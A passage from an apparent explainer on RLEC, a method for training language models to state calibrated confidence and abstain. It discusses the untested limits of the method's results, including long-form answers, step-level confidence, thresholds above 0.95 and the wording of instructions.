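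All eight benchmarks have short answers that a program or another model can mark, so the results don't show whether RLEC could handle a biography or a legal summary. Work by Wu and colleagues on multi-step solutions suggests why this is hard. They could check only the final answer, so they had to combine the confidence in each step into one number before rewarding it. Multiplying the confidences let the model stay overconfident about each step, since ten steps at 0.8 give an overall confidence of 0.11. Using the lowest confidence instead trained the model to find its weakest step, and it rated individual steps better. The critic didn't help with rating steps, because its prediction fell when a contradiction appeared rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

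Thresholds above 0.95 are also untested, so the results don't cover the elevator's capacity, and the accountant is at the very edge of the range. He and colleagues used one instruction in training and testing, and it stated the threshold directly. We don't know whether the same model would abstain correctly if told that an error loses 9 points, or that "I don't know" earns 90 per cent of the credit. Models without this training have reacted strongly to smaller changes in wording. An independent team could test other wordings while repeating the main result, ideally with several training runs per setting and a family of Reinforced Hesitation models trained on the same data for comparison.
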